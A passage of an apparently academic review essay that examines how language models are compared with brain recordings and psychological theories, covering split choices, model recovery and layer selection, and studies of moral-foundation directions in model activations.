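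Schrimpf and colleagues tested other language tasks and found no correlation, which a defender could cite in reply. But they measured how well a model performed a task, while Antonello and Huth measured how much information one representation carried about another. A representation can contain a lot of general information about language and still do poorly on a particular test of grammar.

A second argument came from comparing the layers of a single model, GPT-2 Small. The last of its 12 layers is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth fitted brain activity best, and the twelfth explained nothing significant that the ninth did not. If some part of the brain represented a guess about the next word, the last layer should have fitted that part better than earlier layers did.

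The brain might predict ideas rather than words, or use prediction only to learn. Antonello and Huth find this plausible, but ask supporters of this view to state what it rules out. They see their results as a reason to stop citing brain scores in favour of predictive coding, but not as evidence against it.

### How neighbouring sentences inflate a score

Both sides of that dispute accepted the 2021 scores themselves. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) used the same three sets of recordings to examine what produced those scores.

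Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble one another, partly for reasons unrelated to language. Suppose a person is alert during one passage of four sentences and drowsy during the next. If the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage are in the training data, the response to the third is easy to predict from the responses to the others. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test data at random (a shuffled split), so most test sentences had neighbours in the training data. The usual alternative, a contiguous split, holds out whole passages.

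To measure the problem, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about language. It gives sentences from the same passage similar lists of numbers and sentences from different passages unrelated ones. This model can predict nothing with contiguous splits, but with shuffled splits it beat GPT2-XL in both experiments in the passage data and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Some of that variance may still reflect a response to language, because sentences in the same passage also share a topic.

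The type of split changed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers as well as their scores. The early and late layers fitted best with shuffled splits, and the middle layers fitted best with contiguous ones. Across layers, scores from the two types of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of the remaining fit came from simple properties of the sentences. They calculated the share of a model's fit that simple features account for as

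share = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple features) / R² of the model,

where R² is the proportion of variance explained. If the model explains 10% of the variance, the simple features 9% and both together 11%, the share is 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for practically all of the untrained model's brain score, 98% in one experiment and 100% in the other. An untrained network can represent both. Its first layer tends to produce numbers that are positive on average, so their sum is larger for longer sentences, and the network also tags each token with its position. The result can therefore be explained without the brain-like design that the 2021 study had suggested.

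Length and position accounted for 39% and 61% of the trained GPT2-XL's fit. Adding static word vectors, which represent each word the same way wherever it appears, raised the figures to 81% and 90%. Most of the model's fit could therefore come from information that doesn't require understanding words in context.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 45 models, 36 of them from the original study. Idan Blank co-wrote the 2021 paper and both critiques. The main findings changed when whole passages, sentences or stories were held out.

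| Finding in 2021 | Result with contiguous splits |
|---|---|
| Better word predictors fit the brain better | No significant correlation among models that use context |
| Models that read only from left to right fit best | No consistent advantage |
| Models rank similarly on different recordings | Significant in 1 of 9 comparisons among models that use context |
| Untrained models fit surprisingly well | Position and word count account for over 98% of the fit |

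The correlation with word prediction did return when the candidates included static word vectors. These vectors predict words and fit brain data poorly, so they can create a trend across the whole set even if there is none among the language models.

The advantage of left-to-right models in the 2021 ranking also depended on the method used to get one activation for a whole sentence. When Hadidi and colleagues used the activation at the last token, left-to-right models significantly beat models that read in both directions in 51% of comparisons on the passage data. When they averaged or summed the activations over all the tokens, the figure fell below 10%.

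These results show that the recordings can't determine whether language models fit brains only because they track sentence length and position. The share in the formula measures overlap, which can have more than one cause. In the electrode recordings, activity in many places rises over a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning, so word position may stand in for meaning. The recordings are also small, which puts large models at a disadvantage because a mapping with more inputs needs more data.

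### The defence of brain scores

The strongest defence is that the criticism is correct but limited in scope. In *Open reviews*, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase (2025) called an earlier version of the paper by Hadidi and colleagues "unequivocally correct" about the methodological missteps. But a spot check of work by several other groups found that they had used contiguous splits or held out entire stories. Hadidi and colleagues later reviewed 28 studies of other recordings and found only one that used shuffled splits.

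Nastase also regards the three sets of recordings as unusual. They involve few people and mostly short, artificial material, which may reveal little of what language models contain. The link between word prediction and brain fit has appeared in larger studies, including a 2022 study by Caucheteux and King with about 100 people in each of two types of recording. Hadidi and colleagues agree that evidence from other recordings leans toward supporting the link, though it is mixed. For example, Caucheteux and King also found that brain fit can stop improving with word prediction later in a model's training.

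This defence supports the correlation, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about the brain. Nastase cites Antonello and Huth's result as one of the replications, but they had used their correlation of 0.847 to show how little one can conclude from it. Even if a correlation holds up in better data, general usefulness can still be the cause.

An experiment can separate word prediction from brain fit more directly than a correlation can. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) further trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to fit brain recordings less well. For six participants, this version fit the recordings significantly less well than a version trained to preserve brain fit, but the two did not differ significantly in their ability to model language. Good word prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a good brain fit, although the experiment could have missed a small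 difference in language ability.

Lepori (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, defends the match between models and brains without claiming that the brain predicts words. Lepori broke model activations down into many separate features and used them to predict the brain responses of eight people who had listened to 200 varied sentences. The features that best explained the responses tended to be those that capture the most general information in the model. This is evidence against the worry that a fitted mapping relies on obscure features of the activations, and it fits Antonello and Huth's account well. Lepori also found that surprisal, a single number for how unexpected a word is, explained responses in frontal language areas relatively well on its own. Predictability seems to matter in those areas, but the model's full geometry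 may add little.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found evidence that a model's individual units match brain activity slightly better than arbitrary mixtures of those units do. Neither a fitted mapping nor similarity analysis can detect this difference. Rotating a model's activations mixes its units but preserves every distance and angle, so similarity analysis gives the same result, and a fitted mapping can undo the rotation. The study matched each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, with the single unit that predicted it best. Rotation then lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and it did so for all 12 models. But the correlations are tiny, and the study used the same passage recordings, so units that track sentence position might produce part of the effect.

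The passage recordings raise a similar problem for *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*. It found that only models trained on human language match the brain, which suggests the match is not purely a statistical artefact. It also found that the match depends on positional encoding, the part of a model that records word order, so sentence structure may matter. However, the study's 243 sentences and six participants correspond to one of the two passage experiments, in which sentence length and position accounted for 61% of GPT2-XL's fit.

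Even when language models improve on simple word vectors, the improvement can be modest. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), a late layer of BERT explained variance that the input layer did not in 46 brain regions, and the reverse was true in none. Yet across the whole brain, models that use context had no broad advantage over a good set of static word vectors. The combined evidence supports a real match between language models and brains, but the match does little to identify which computation they share.

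### A test that no model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set out requirements for a stronger claim of alignment and tested six language models against them. A model's activations had to predict brain responses better than a simple baseline and the best of several demanding controls. The model also had to reproduce the pattern of relationships among parts of the brain, much as *Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes for vision. Removing one kind of information, such as how surprising a word is, had to worsen predictions of the matching brain responses more than predictions of other responses. Finally, the model's score had to come reasonably close to the reliability of the brain recordings.

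None of the 146 comparisons in the final table passed. Each combined these tests for one model on one set of recordings. The results would have looked very different under looser rules.

| Test | Comparisons | Positive under a looser rule | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting responses | 414 | 196 beat the simple baseline | 0 |
| Relationships among brain areas | 2,304 | 1,224 showed some similarity | 0 |
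| Removing information | 4,320 | 2,710 showed a drop in the score | 0 |

The final table uses an all-or-nothing rule, so an excellent result on one test can't make up for a failure on another. A candidate with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of six conditions would meet them all only 53% of the time. Jia acknowledges that the rule is conservative, but this alone can't explain the result, because no comparison passed even the first test.

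The strictness of that first test matters more. A model has to beat the best of eight controls, so if its activations and the controls were equally good apart from random error, it would come first only one time in nine. Some of the controls, such as shuffling the labels of a model's layers, may also retain information about language. Jia notes that severe controls can absorb part of what they should isolate. Even so, 218 of the 414 comparisons failed against the simple baseline, before the severe controls were applied.

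A more serious concern is that only 35 of the 414 comparisons produced a positive correlation between predicted and recorded responses, a result most research groups get routinely. The study used brain data and model activations that had already been processed, and the processing may have removed much of what a language model could predict. The largest of the six models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 comparisons came from one set of recordings.

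Jia checked that the method could give a positive answer. It detected an artificial signal and the times at which words began. The most relevant check replaced the model with a brain recording and tested whether it matched another brain recording. This succeeded in one set of recordings and failed in another, each of which supplied only 6 of the 146 comparisons. If one human brain can't pass the test against another in some recordings, a language model's failure there is weak evidence that the model differs from the brain. The study is best read as showing how many favourable results disappear under stronger controls, and Jia does not offer it as a verdict on language models in general.

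### Simulating data from a known winner

All these disputes concern real brains, where nobody knows the right answer. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating data from a known source, an approach called model recovery. Researchers analyse the simulated data as if they came from people and check whether the true source ranks first. If it doesn't, they have little reason to trust the same ranking on real brain data.

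Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with 20 vision models and a collection of 4.5 million human judgments. In each trial, a person had seen three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. To make a model produce such choices, Avitan and Golan first reshaped its representations with a fitted linear mapping so that they matched the human judgments as closely as possible. They then turned the similarities among three images, a, b and c, into probabilities:

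P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)].

Here S_bc is the similarity of b and c, and T controls how random the choices are. The more alike two images are, the more often the model picks the third as the odd one out. If S_bc is 2, S_ab is 1, S_ac is 0 and T is 1, it picks a with probability 0.67, c with 0.24 and b with 0.09.

People disagree about these choices too, so the simulations needed a realistic amount of noise. When 30 people judged the same 1,000 sets of images, each person's answer matched the majority choice of the others 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan adjusted T for each model until its simulated choices were as variable as people's. This makes the noise ceiling part of the simulation, whereas Schrimpf and colleagues applied it afterwards as a correction.

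One study simulated choices from each of 20 models in turn, fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and repeated this 30 times for each amount of data. Guessing would identify the right model 5% of the time. The model that generated the data fit best less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million.

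Millions of trials should have removed most of the random error, so the remaining mistakes were systematic. One model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly came first on data that another model had produced. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Adding ten more models lowered the figure to about 70%.

Avitan and Golan identified two causes. The first is that the fitted mapping changes a model's geometry. Suppose model A starts far from human judgments, so the mapping has to reshape it heavily, while model B starts close to them. Data simulated from the reshaped A will resemble human judgments, and B can match them with little adjustment. Fitting the original A to the same data requires relearning the whole transformation from limited data, with a penalty on large changes, so B can predict A's data better than A does.

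The second cause is the number of dimensions along which a model's reshaped representations vary substantially. Models with more of these dimensions were less often the best fit to their own data. One plausible reason is that the fitting procedure must recover more from the same noisy choices.

Avitan and Golan also compared four levels of flexibility, from no fitting at all to a full matrix of weights. Each increase in flexibility made the models match human choices more closely, but also made it harder to identify which model had generated the simulated data. At the most flexible level, several models came close to the noise ceiling on the human data, and none was significantly better than all the others.

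Recovery rates give a likelihood ratio. Suppose A wins on 80% of datasets simulated from A and 40% of those simulated from B. If A wins on the real data, the likelihood ratio for A over B is 0.8/0.4, or 2. If A won on only 1% of the datasets simulated from B, the same win would give a ratio of 80. The size of A's lead isn't enough to tell which case applies.

The exact percentages may not apply to brain scores. Avitan and Golan caution that the trade-off could be milder or more severe for brain responses, which are continuous and come from many places at once. Their test was also easier than real research in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates. No artificial network is the human brain, so the winner of a real comparison is at best the closest of several inaccurate candidates.

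### How the choice of layer can reverse a ranking

A ranking can depend on which layer represents each model, even without a fitted mapping. Several studies had found that larger language models predict human reading times worse than smaller ones, and some researchers concluded that the larger models were implausible as accounts of human reading. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* notes that those studies used only the models' final output. The paper also derived next-word probabilities from the internal layers and found that larger models then fitted human reading at least as well as smaller ones. The same held for eye movements and for the N400, an electrical brain response to words.

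The best-fitting layer depended on the measure. Earlier layers corresponded more closely to quick eye movements, and later ones to slower signals such as the N400. With the same models and readers, researchers could therefore conclude that small models were more human-like if they compared only final layers, or the opposite if they searched all the layers.

Searching all the layers, however, gives deeper models the advantage that Gröger and colleagues tried to correct for. Suppose every layer's score contained independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score among 12 equally good layers would then exceed the true score by about 0.016 on average, and the highest among 48 by about 0.022. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real advantage is smaller. Hadidi and colleagues dealt with it by giving their simple models 48 settings to choose from, the same as the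 number of layers in GPT2-XL. They also repeated the analysis with settings chosen on separate data, and the results hardly changed. A researcher can instead choose the layer in advance, but only with an independent reason to prefer it.

### What carries over to psychological theories

When researchers compare psychological theories, the language model is the target and the theories are the candidates. Sentence length and position accounted for much of GPT2-XL's brain score, and the favourability of trait words could likewise account for much of a personality theory's fit. Before crediting the Big Five with a good fit, researchers could build a baseline from favourability and static word vectors and use the same formula to calculate how much of the fit the baseline accounts for.

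Antonello and Huth's argument also applies here. A theory may fit a model better because it captures some broad feature of how people write, even if the rest of the theory is wrong. Astrology, already suggested as a control, could serve the same purpose as the German translation test.

The problem with shuffled splits affects trained probes but not similarity analysis, which has no separate training and test data. Researchers often write many test sentences from the same template or about the same situation. If some variants of a story about a disloyal friend are in a probe's training data and others are in its test data, the probe can succeed by recognizing the story. Keeping all variants of a story in the same set would prevent this.

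The trade-off between accuracy and identifiability is weaker when a theory's predictions are fixed. For example, a theory that places values at equal steps around a circle has no weights to fit. But researchers reintroduce flexibility if they adjust the spacing to suit the model, or try several layers, prompts and ways of extracting directions and keep the best fit.

Fixed predictions also make model recovery easy. The earlier example compared a circle theory and a two-group theory on six pairs of concepts. Suppose the two-group theory correctly describes the model's geometry, but every measured similarity contains independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two-group theory then has the higher correlation 88% of the time. The same is true of the circle theory when it is correct, so a higher correlation for either theory has a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.12, or about 7,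 in its favor. If the error doubles, the correct theory has the higher correlation only 72% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 2.5. A real study would need a realistic estimate of the error, part of which would be shared between similarities that involve the same concept.

Such a simulation can't show that both theories are wrong. If all four concepts were equally similar, random error would determine which theory fit better, and each would win half the time. Simulating data from structures that neither theory predicts would show how often the method still produces a winner. Ranking theories that make different kinds or numbers of predictions requires further precautions.

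Choosing better test material could help more than collecting more of the same. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, used controlled sentences to separate the meanings of words from the structure that combines them. They found that models with explicit sentence structure captured meaning much as the brain does, while large language models captured it differently. Researchers comparing theories of personality could also focus on the traits that the theories group differently, instead of averaging over thousands of pairs on which the theories agree.

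Noise ceilings apply only partly to language models. A language model computes the same activations each time it processes the same text, unlike a brain, whose responses vary. The uncertainty comes from the choice of texts, prompts and concepts. Researchers could estimate a ceiling by extracting the directions from two separate sets of texts and checking how well the resulting similarity matrices agree. If a theory's similarity matrix comes from human ratings, they would also need to measure how reliable those ratings are.

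The biggest difference is what each comparison can reveal about people. A brain score compares a model with recordings of human brains, so even a disputed result concerns those brains. But researchers can find that one psychological theory fits a language model's internals better than all its rivals without collecting any new data from people.

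## Moral foundations and the dispute over one or many moral dimensions

Suppose someone burns their country's flag in private. Many people think this is wrong, but psychologists disagree about why. According to Moral Foundations Theory, disloyalty alone can make the act seem wrong. According to the theory of dyadic morality, people condemn the act because they perceive it as harming someone or something. Yu and colleagues offered the geometry of language models as evidence in this dispute, and Reblitz-Richardson used similar methods to test how the moral foundations relate to one another. The two sets of results agree more than they appear to, but both theories can accommodate them.

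### The dispute among psychologists

Moral Foundations Theory holds that care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity each helped human ancestors solve a different problem. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), which introduces a collection of Reddit posts labelled by foundation, describes plurality as the theory's most important idea and the original five foundations as only one possible set. For example, researchers later proposed splitting the original fairness foundation into equality and proportionality.

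In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Schein and Gray argue that moral judgement depends on perceived harm, which they define as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. The victim can be a child, an animal, a soul or the social order, so people may disagree about morality because they see different victims. As evidence, Schein and Gray cite experiments with made-up verbs, in which people who read that a man "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" judged that he did something immoral. Adding a victim, an intention or suffering to such sentences increased condemnation, even when people had to answer quickly.

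Schein and Gray also argue that people's judgements about the five foundations are too similar to come from five separate mechanisms. On a questionnaire that proponents of Moral Foundations Theory designed, loyalty and authority correlate at 0.88, sanctity and authority at 0.80, and care and fairness at 0.72. Another study found correlations above 0.87 between judgements of harm and of sanctity, which are supposedly the most distinct pair.

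Haidt, Graham and Ditto (2015), proponents of Moral Foundations Theory, replied to earlier versions of these arguments in a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They accept that harm is the most common moral concern and that people tend to imagine a victim when none is obvious. But they argue that harm can be central to morality without being all of it, and that fairness repeatedly emerged as a separate concern in the dyadic theorists' own data. They also criticize experiments that found little difference between liberals and conservatives for using samples of only 79 to 111 people and counting moderates as conservatives.

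Each side accuses the other of changing its theory when challenged, and each can quote the other in support. Haidt, Graham and Ditto say that dyadic theorists announce that all morality reduces to harm but test only whether harm is central. Schein and Gray say that their opponents used to describe the foundations as "little switches in the brain" and have retreated to a weaker claim that no data could contradict.

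### What each theory predicts about a model

Each theory's predictions for a language model depend on which version a researcher tests. The last column of this table gives a reasonable interpretation of each version.

| Claim about people | Who presents it | Moral directions in a model |
|---|---|---|
| The foundations are separate mechanisms | Schein and Gray, about their opponents | Nearly perpendicular |
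| The foundations are distinct concerns that can overlap | Haidt, Graham and Ditto, about their own theory | Partly similar |
| All morality reduces to harm | Haidt, Graham and Ditto, about their opponents | Nearly identical |
| Moral concerns are varieties of perceived harm | Schein and Gray, about their own theory | Partly similar |

In their theory of dyadic morality, Schein and Gray regard immorality as a combination of a broken norm, negative feeling and perceived harm, and they reject the idea of a single harm module. They compare the foundations to genres of music, which differ without needing separate mechanisms. On this view, moral directions should have something in common but also differ, rather than reduce to a single dominant axis, which is the simplest prediction from dyadic morality.

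A simple formula shows why the two moderate versions are hard to tell apart. Suppose each moral direction combines a shared part, u, with a part of its own, eᵢ, and that all these parts have length one and are perpendicular:

vᵢ = √c · u + √(1 − c) · eᵢ.

The cosine between any two directions is then c. A value near 1 would rule out distinct foundations and a value near 0 would rule out a common ingredient, but the moderate versions of both theories allow almost any value in between. They differ in that dyadic morality requires the shared part to be perceived harm, while Moral Foundations Theory requires the separate parts to influence moral judgement in their own right.

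### Five directions in 14 models

Yu and colleagues studied seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The models ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. After extracting a direction for each foundation from short scenarios, they tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The dot product of a post's activation with a direction gave the post a score. For each foundation, they compared the scores of posts about that foundation with the scores of a non-moral baseline:

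standardized distance = distance between the two sets of scores / spread within the sets.

The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores in one set would have to move to match the other. All 35 tests, one for each of five foundations in each of seven base models, showed a significant separation, with standardized distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Yu and colleagues base their case for pluralism on these separations, which they say arise from predicting text alone.

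The separations are modest. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the two curves would overlap by 94% at a distance of 0.16 and by 72% at 0.71. These are also best-case figures, because each comes from the layer with the largest separation among those where posts about the foundation scored higher than the baseline, as expected. In the base versions of the two Llama models, this order was reversed in a third of the layers of one model and a quarter of the layers of the other.

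A bigger problem is that all 35 tests compare a foundation with non-moral text, never with another foundation. Suppose a model had only one moral direction, which registered any wrongdoing. Posts about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity would all score above the non-moral baseline on it, so the model would pass all 35 tests without distinguishing any foundation from another. The result is about equally likely with one moral dimension or five, so it is little evidence for pluralism.

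The steering experiments have a similar limitation. Yu and colleagues added each direction to the activations and scored the models' answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, the score for the matching foundation rose and fell almost in proportion to the amount added. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked, so the steering did not simply disrupt the models. This is good evidence that the directions can affect output as well as encode information. But a single direction that made a model give more weight to every moral concern would also raise the score for every foundation. Evidence for five dimensions has to show, for example, that steering towards loyalty changes answers about loyalty more than answers about care.

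Reblitz-Richardson ran a preliminary comparison of that kind on OLMo-2 7B. Removing a foundation's direction from the activations impaired the model more on text about that foundation than on text about the others, and adding the direction also affected the matching foundation more than the others. But the experiment included no random directions for comparison, and the largest effects came from adding much more of a direction than the model's activations normally contain.

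Yu and colleagues tested the difference between two foundations more directly in a second steering experiment. They subtracted the average activation for authority from the average for care and steered the models along the result. In 76% of 84 comparisons, the models' answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's values shifted in the direction that earlier research on people would predict. This is some evidence that care and authority affect output differently, but it can't show whether all five foundations have distinct effects.

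### How the foundations relate to one another

In a more relevant analysis in the paper's appendix, Yu and colleagues compared the foundations with one another in all 14 models. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in every model, with standardized distances between 0.06 and 0.27. Sanctity was distinct from the other four in 12 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the distance from authority was 0.82 for sanctity and 0.07 for loyalty. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although Moral Foundations Theory groups it with care.

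These distances suggest roughly three clusters: care, sanctity, and a group containing fairness, loyalty and authority. This fits neither a single axis nor five well-separated foundations. It also doesn't match the division between individualizing and binding foundations, which would put sanctity with loyalty and authority.

Proponents of Moral Foundations Theory can reasonably reply that their theory does not depend on that division. Yu and colleagues cite cross-cultural research in which the relationships between foundations varied widely and no single grouping held everywhere. Proponents can also point out that sanctity, the foundation whose independence from harm the two sides dispute most, stands out most clearly in the models.

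But sanctity may stand out because of its subject matter. Posts about sanctity tend to concern sex, religion and disgust, which would make them easy to distinguish from posts about bosses or governments even if people condemned all of these things because they saw harm in them. People's ratings, which measured how they judged violations, are closely correlated for harm and sanctity. This suggests that people can judge violations similarly even when the subject matter differs. The models place care and sanctity far apart, perhaps because their activations reflect what the texts are about.

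Yu and colleagues warn that the appendix results do not directly test Moral Foundations Theory as an account of human morality. They suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority are close together because of the training text and later training that rewards compliance. But loyalty and authority were also close in the seven base models, which had no such later training. The warning applies equally to the separations in the main text. If the distances between foundations reflect how a model was trained and not how people think, so do the distances between foundations and non-moral text, which are the only distances the paper uses in its case for pluralism.

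### Six directions with something in common

Reblitz-Richardson studied three base models from the OLMo family, included liberty as a sixth foundation, and considered three possible patterns. The six directions could collapse into one (cosines near 1), be isolated (cosines near 0), or fall in between, which Reblitz-Richardson calls integration.

In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the moral directions was about 0.26 in the layers where the directions were reliable, so the result was integration. The six non-moral concepts described earlier averaged only 0.013 with matched neutral sentences, so the moral directions share something that arbitrary concepts don't. In the formula above, c would be 0.26, so 26% of each direction's squared length would lie along the shared part and the other 74% would be specific to that direction.

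A dyadic theorist could interpret the 26% as perceived harm, and a proponent of Moral Foundations Theory could interpret the 74% as the separate foundations. The exact split depends on the method, so it hardly matters. At the first layer, the average cosine was 0.22 with trained probes and 0.41 with differences of means.

The paper also found that the six directions span five dimensions. This gives little support for pluralism, because the calculation first subtracted the average direction, and six centred directions can't span more than five dimensions. Six random directions would also span five. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and treats the number only as evidence that the directions have not collapsed into one.

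The changes during training are just as open to interpretation. The average cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, and then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. A dyadic theorist might say that the model learned a general idea of harm and then its varieties, while a pluralist might say that the foundations became more distinct as the model learned more about them.

Better evidence for distinct foundations comes from moral dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, one for each pair of foundations, and measured how much of each dilemma's direction could be built from the directions of its two foundations. A conflict between care and authority might involve a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Averaged over layers, the share was 9.1%, compared with 3.9% for pairs of foundations that the dilemma did not involve. If the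 six foundation directions differed only by random error, the two figures should have been about equal. The difference shows that the parts of the directions that differ carry information about new texts, though that information could be about topics such as hospitals and rules. On average, about nine tenths of a dilemma's direction lay outside the directions of its two foundations.

### A test with ten possible results

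To test whether the directions fall into the individualizing and binding groups, Reblitz-Richardson calculated how much more similar they were within the two groups than between them, then repeated the calculation for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. The p-value is the share of divisions for which this difference is at least as large as it is for the predicted one.

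There are only ten ways to make the division, because the 20 possible choices of a group of three count each division twice. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Reblitz-Richardson states this limit and describes the result as a lack of evidence for the grouping, not as evidence that the grouping is absent.

The result is still some evidence that the model lacks the predicted grouping. At the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, so the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth out of ten. Suppose it would rank in the top three 80% of the time if the model had the grouping, and 30% of the time by chance. Ranking fourth or lower would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.7, which would lower even odds that the model has the grouping to 2 to 7. The 16 layers shouldn't count as 16 separate results, because neighbouring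 layers contain much the same information.

More test sentences would make the six directions more accurate, but only more foundations would increase the number of possible divisions. The five foundations that Yu and colleagues used can also be divided into a pair and a trio in only ten ways. Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality while keeping liberty would give seven foundations. If four counted as individualizing, there would be 35 possible divisions and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.029.

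### Care, sanctity and the training text

Reblitz-Richardson reports a recurring pair, care and sanctity, instead of the predicted groups. The two fell into the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers, and Reblitz-Richardson suggests this is because both involve protecting something vulnerable.

Although the clustering repeatedly pairs care with sanctity, the two are less similar than the average pair at all three layers for which the paper prints the cosines in full. At layer 15, their cosine is 0.20, against an average of 0.26 for all pairs and 0.42 for loyalty and authority. Care and sanctity are also the two foundations least similar to the rest, with average cosines of 0.21 and 0.22 with the other five. The pair may keep recurring because the clustering method has to put every foundation in a group, so it can join two outliers once the others have been grouped.

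On this reading, the two studies agree closely. The last column of the table refers to layers 7 and 15 of OLMo-2 1B, where the directions are more reliable than at the first layer.

| Pattern | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority are close | All 14 models | Closest of the 15 pairs at both layers |
| Sanctity stands apart | 12 of 14 models | Second least similar to the rest at both layers |
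| Fairness is closer to authority than to care | 12 of 14 models | At both layers |

The studies used different models, sentences and measures of similarity, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to any one of them. Only the first row fits the theory's two groups.

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the structure to "corpus statistics", meaning patterns in the training text, but did not analyse a corpus. The evidence offered is that the structure did not match the theory's groups and was similar across models of different designs. Those models had comparable training text, as the explanation requires. But they were also tested on the same sentences, which could have produced the similarity instead.

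Word counts from OLMo-2's public training data could test the claim. If loyalty and authority occurred together more often than any other pair, and care and sanctity occurred least often with the others, corpus statistics would be a good explanation.

### Categories that the researchers supplied

Both studies began with texts sorted by foundation, and almost any set of labels would have produced a direction for each category. Reblitz-Richardson's probes reached perfect accuracy on grammatical tense and on topic as easily as on the moral foundations. If researchers sorted texts about murder into stabbings, poisonings and shootings, they would probably find three separable directions, but this would not show that each method of killing has its own moral foundation.

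Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one Llama model, they found that some features related to care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. A model can therefore separate two varieties of harm, just as it can separate harm from disloyalty. A useful control would be to extract directions for five varieties of harm and measure how far apart they are. If they were as distinct as the five foundations, the distinctness of the foundations would not support pluralism.

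Other features suggest that a foundation's direction can pick up topics with little moral content. The features linked to authority included one for organizational management and another for job titles such as "assistant professor". A text can mention an institution without raising the moral question of whether people ought to obey authority.

When Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group OLMo-2 7B's representations of moral sentences without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. Adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, never exceeded 0.032. The foundations are therefore not the main way in which the sentences differ inside the model. The groups probably reflected topic or style, or no real structure, since they were poorly separated. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the algorithm found what moral sentences have in common, but a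 feature that all the sentences share equally can't sort them into groups. The result doesn't support harm as the single moral dimension either, because the study didn't check whether the groups differed in how harmful the acts were.

### Sentences written to fit the theory

The wording of the test sentences may have separated the foundations before any model processed them. Yu and colleagues took a published set of scenarios that psychologists had written to represent the foundations and used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to expand each category to more than 200 scenarios. For emotional harm, they told gpt-5-mini to exclude physical harm, threats, authority roles and conflicts between groups, and to write about strangers rather than family, close friends or people in a hierarchy.

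Such instructions produce good examples of a single foundation, but they also remove any overlap between foundations. A direction that separates care from authority could be detecting only whether a scenario mentions a boss or a stranger. In real life, people often see several things wrong with the same act. A manager who humiliates an employee, for example, is being cruel, acting unfairly and abusing authority.

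Experts checked that the generated scenarios had the right labels. In a separate survey, 39 participants rated the original scenarios 3.45 out of 5 for wrongness and the generated ones 3.31, close enough to count as equivalent. But the survey did not measure which other foundations each scenario might involve.

The Reddit posts are a better test because people wrote them without the theory in mind. But annotators sorted them into the theory's categories, and Yu and colleagues kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label. This made the categories clearer by removing the posts in which foundations overlap, which are the ones a dyadic theorist would most want to examine.

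Reblitz-Richardson used sentences that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had generated from handwritten examples, with automatic checks and a language model judging the quality of the neutral versions. The model that wrote the sentences had probably read about Moral Foundations Theory. This gives the theory's literature another way to influence the result, even if the model being tested has never seen it:

theory's literature → model that writes the sentences → test sentences → directions

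As a check, Reblitz-Richardson extracted a second set of directions from 30 of the psychologists' original scenarios. The two directions for each foundation had a positive cosine, between 0.07 and 0.21, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as evidence that the directions reflect the model rather than one dataset. But directions for different foundations within the same dataset were more alike, with average cosines of 0.41 for the generated sentences and 0.62 for the scenarios at the layers shown. The direction for authority therefore depended more on the dataset it came from than on the foundation it was meant to represent.

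Psychologists would normally expect the opposite, that two measures of the same attribute should agree better than measures of different attributes that use the same method. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because five scenarios per foundation give a noisy direction, and a shared neutral baseline makes all the directions in a dataset more alike. Still, the evidence is weak that the directions represent foundations rather than particular sets of sentences. A stronger check would be whether the authority direction in one dataset is closer to the authority direction in the other than to that other dataset's care or sanctity directions.

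### The missing control for emotion

The shared part of the moral directions could be harm or emotion. Sentences about betrayal and cruelty illustrate different foundations, but both are more upsetting than their neutral counterparts. Reblitz-Richardson calls emotion the main unresolved alternative and describes a control for it, but did not run the control.

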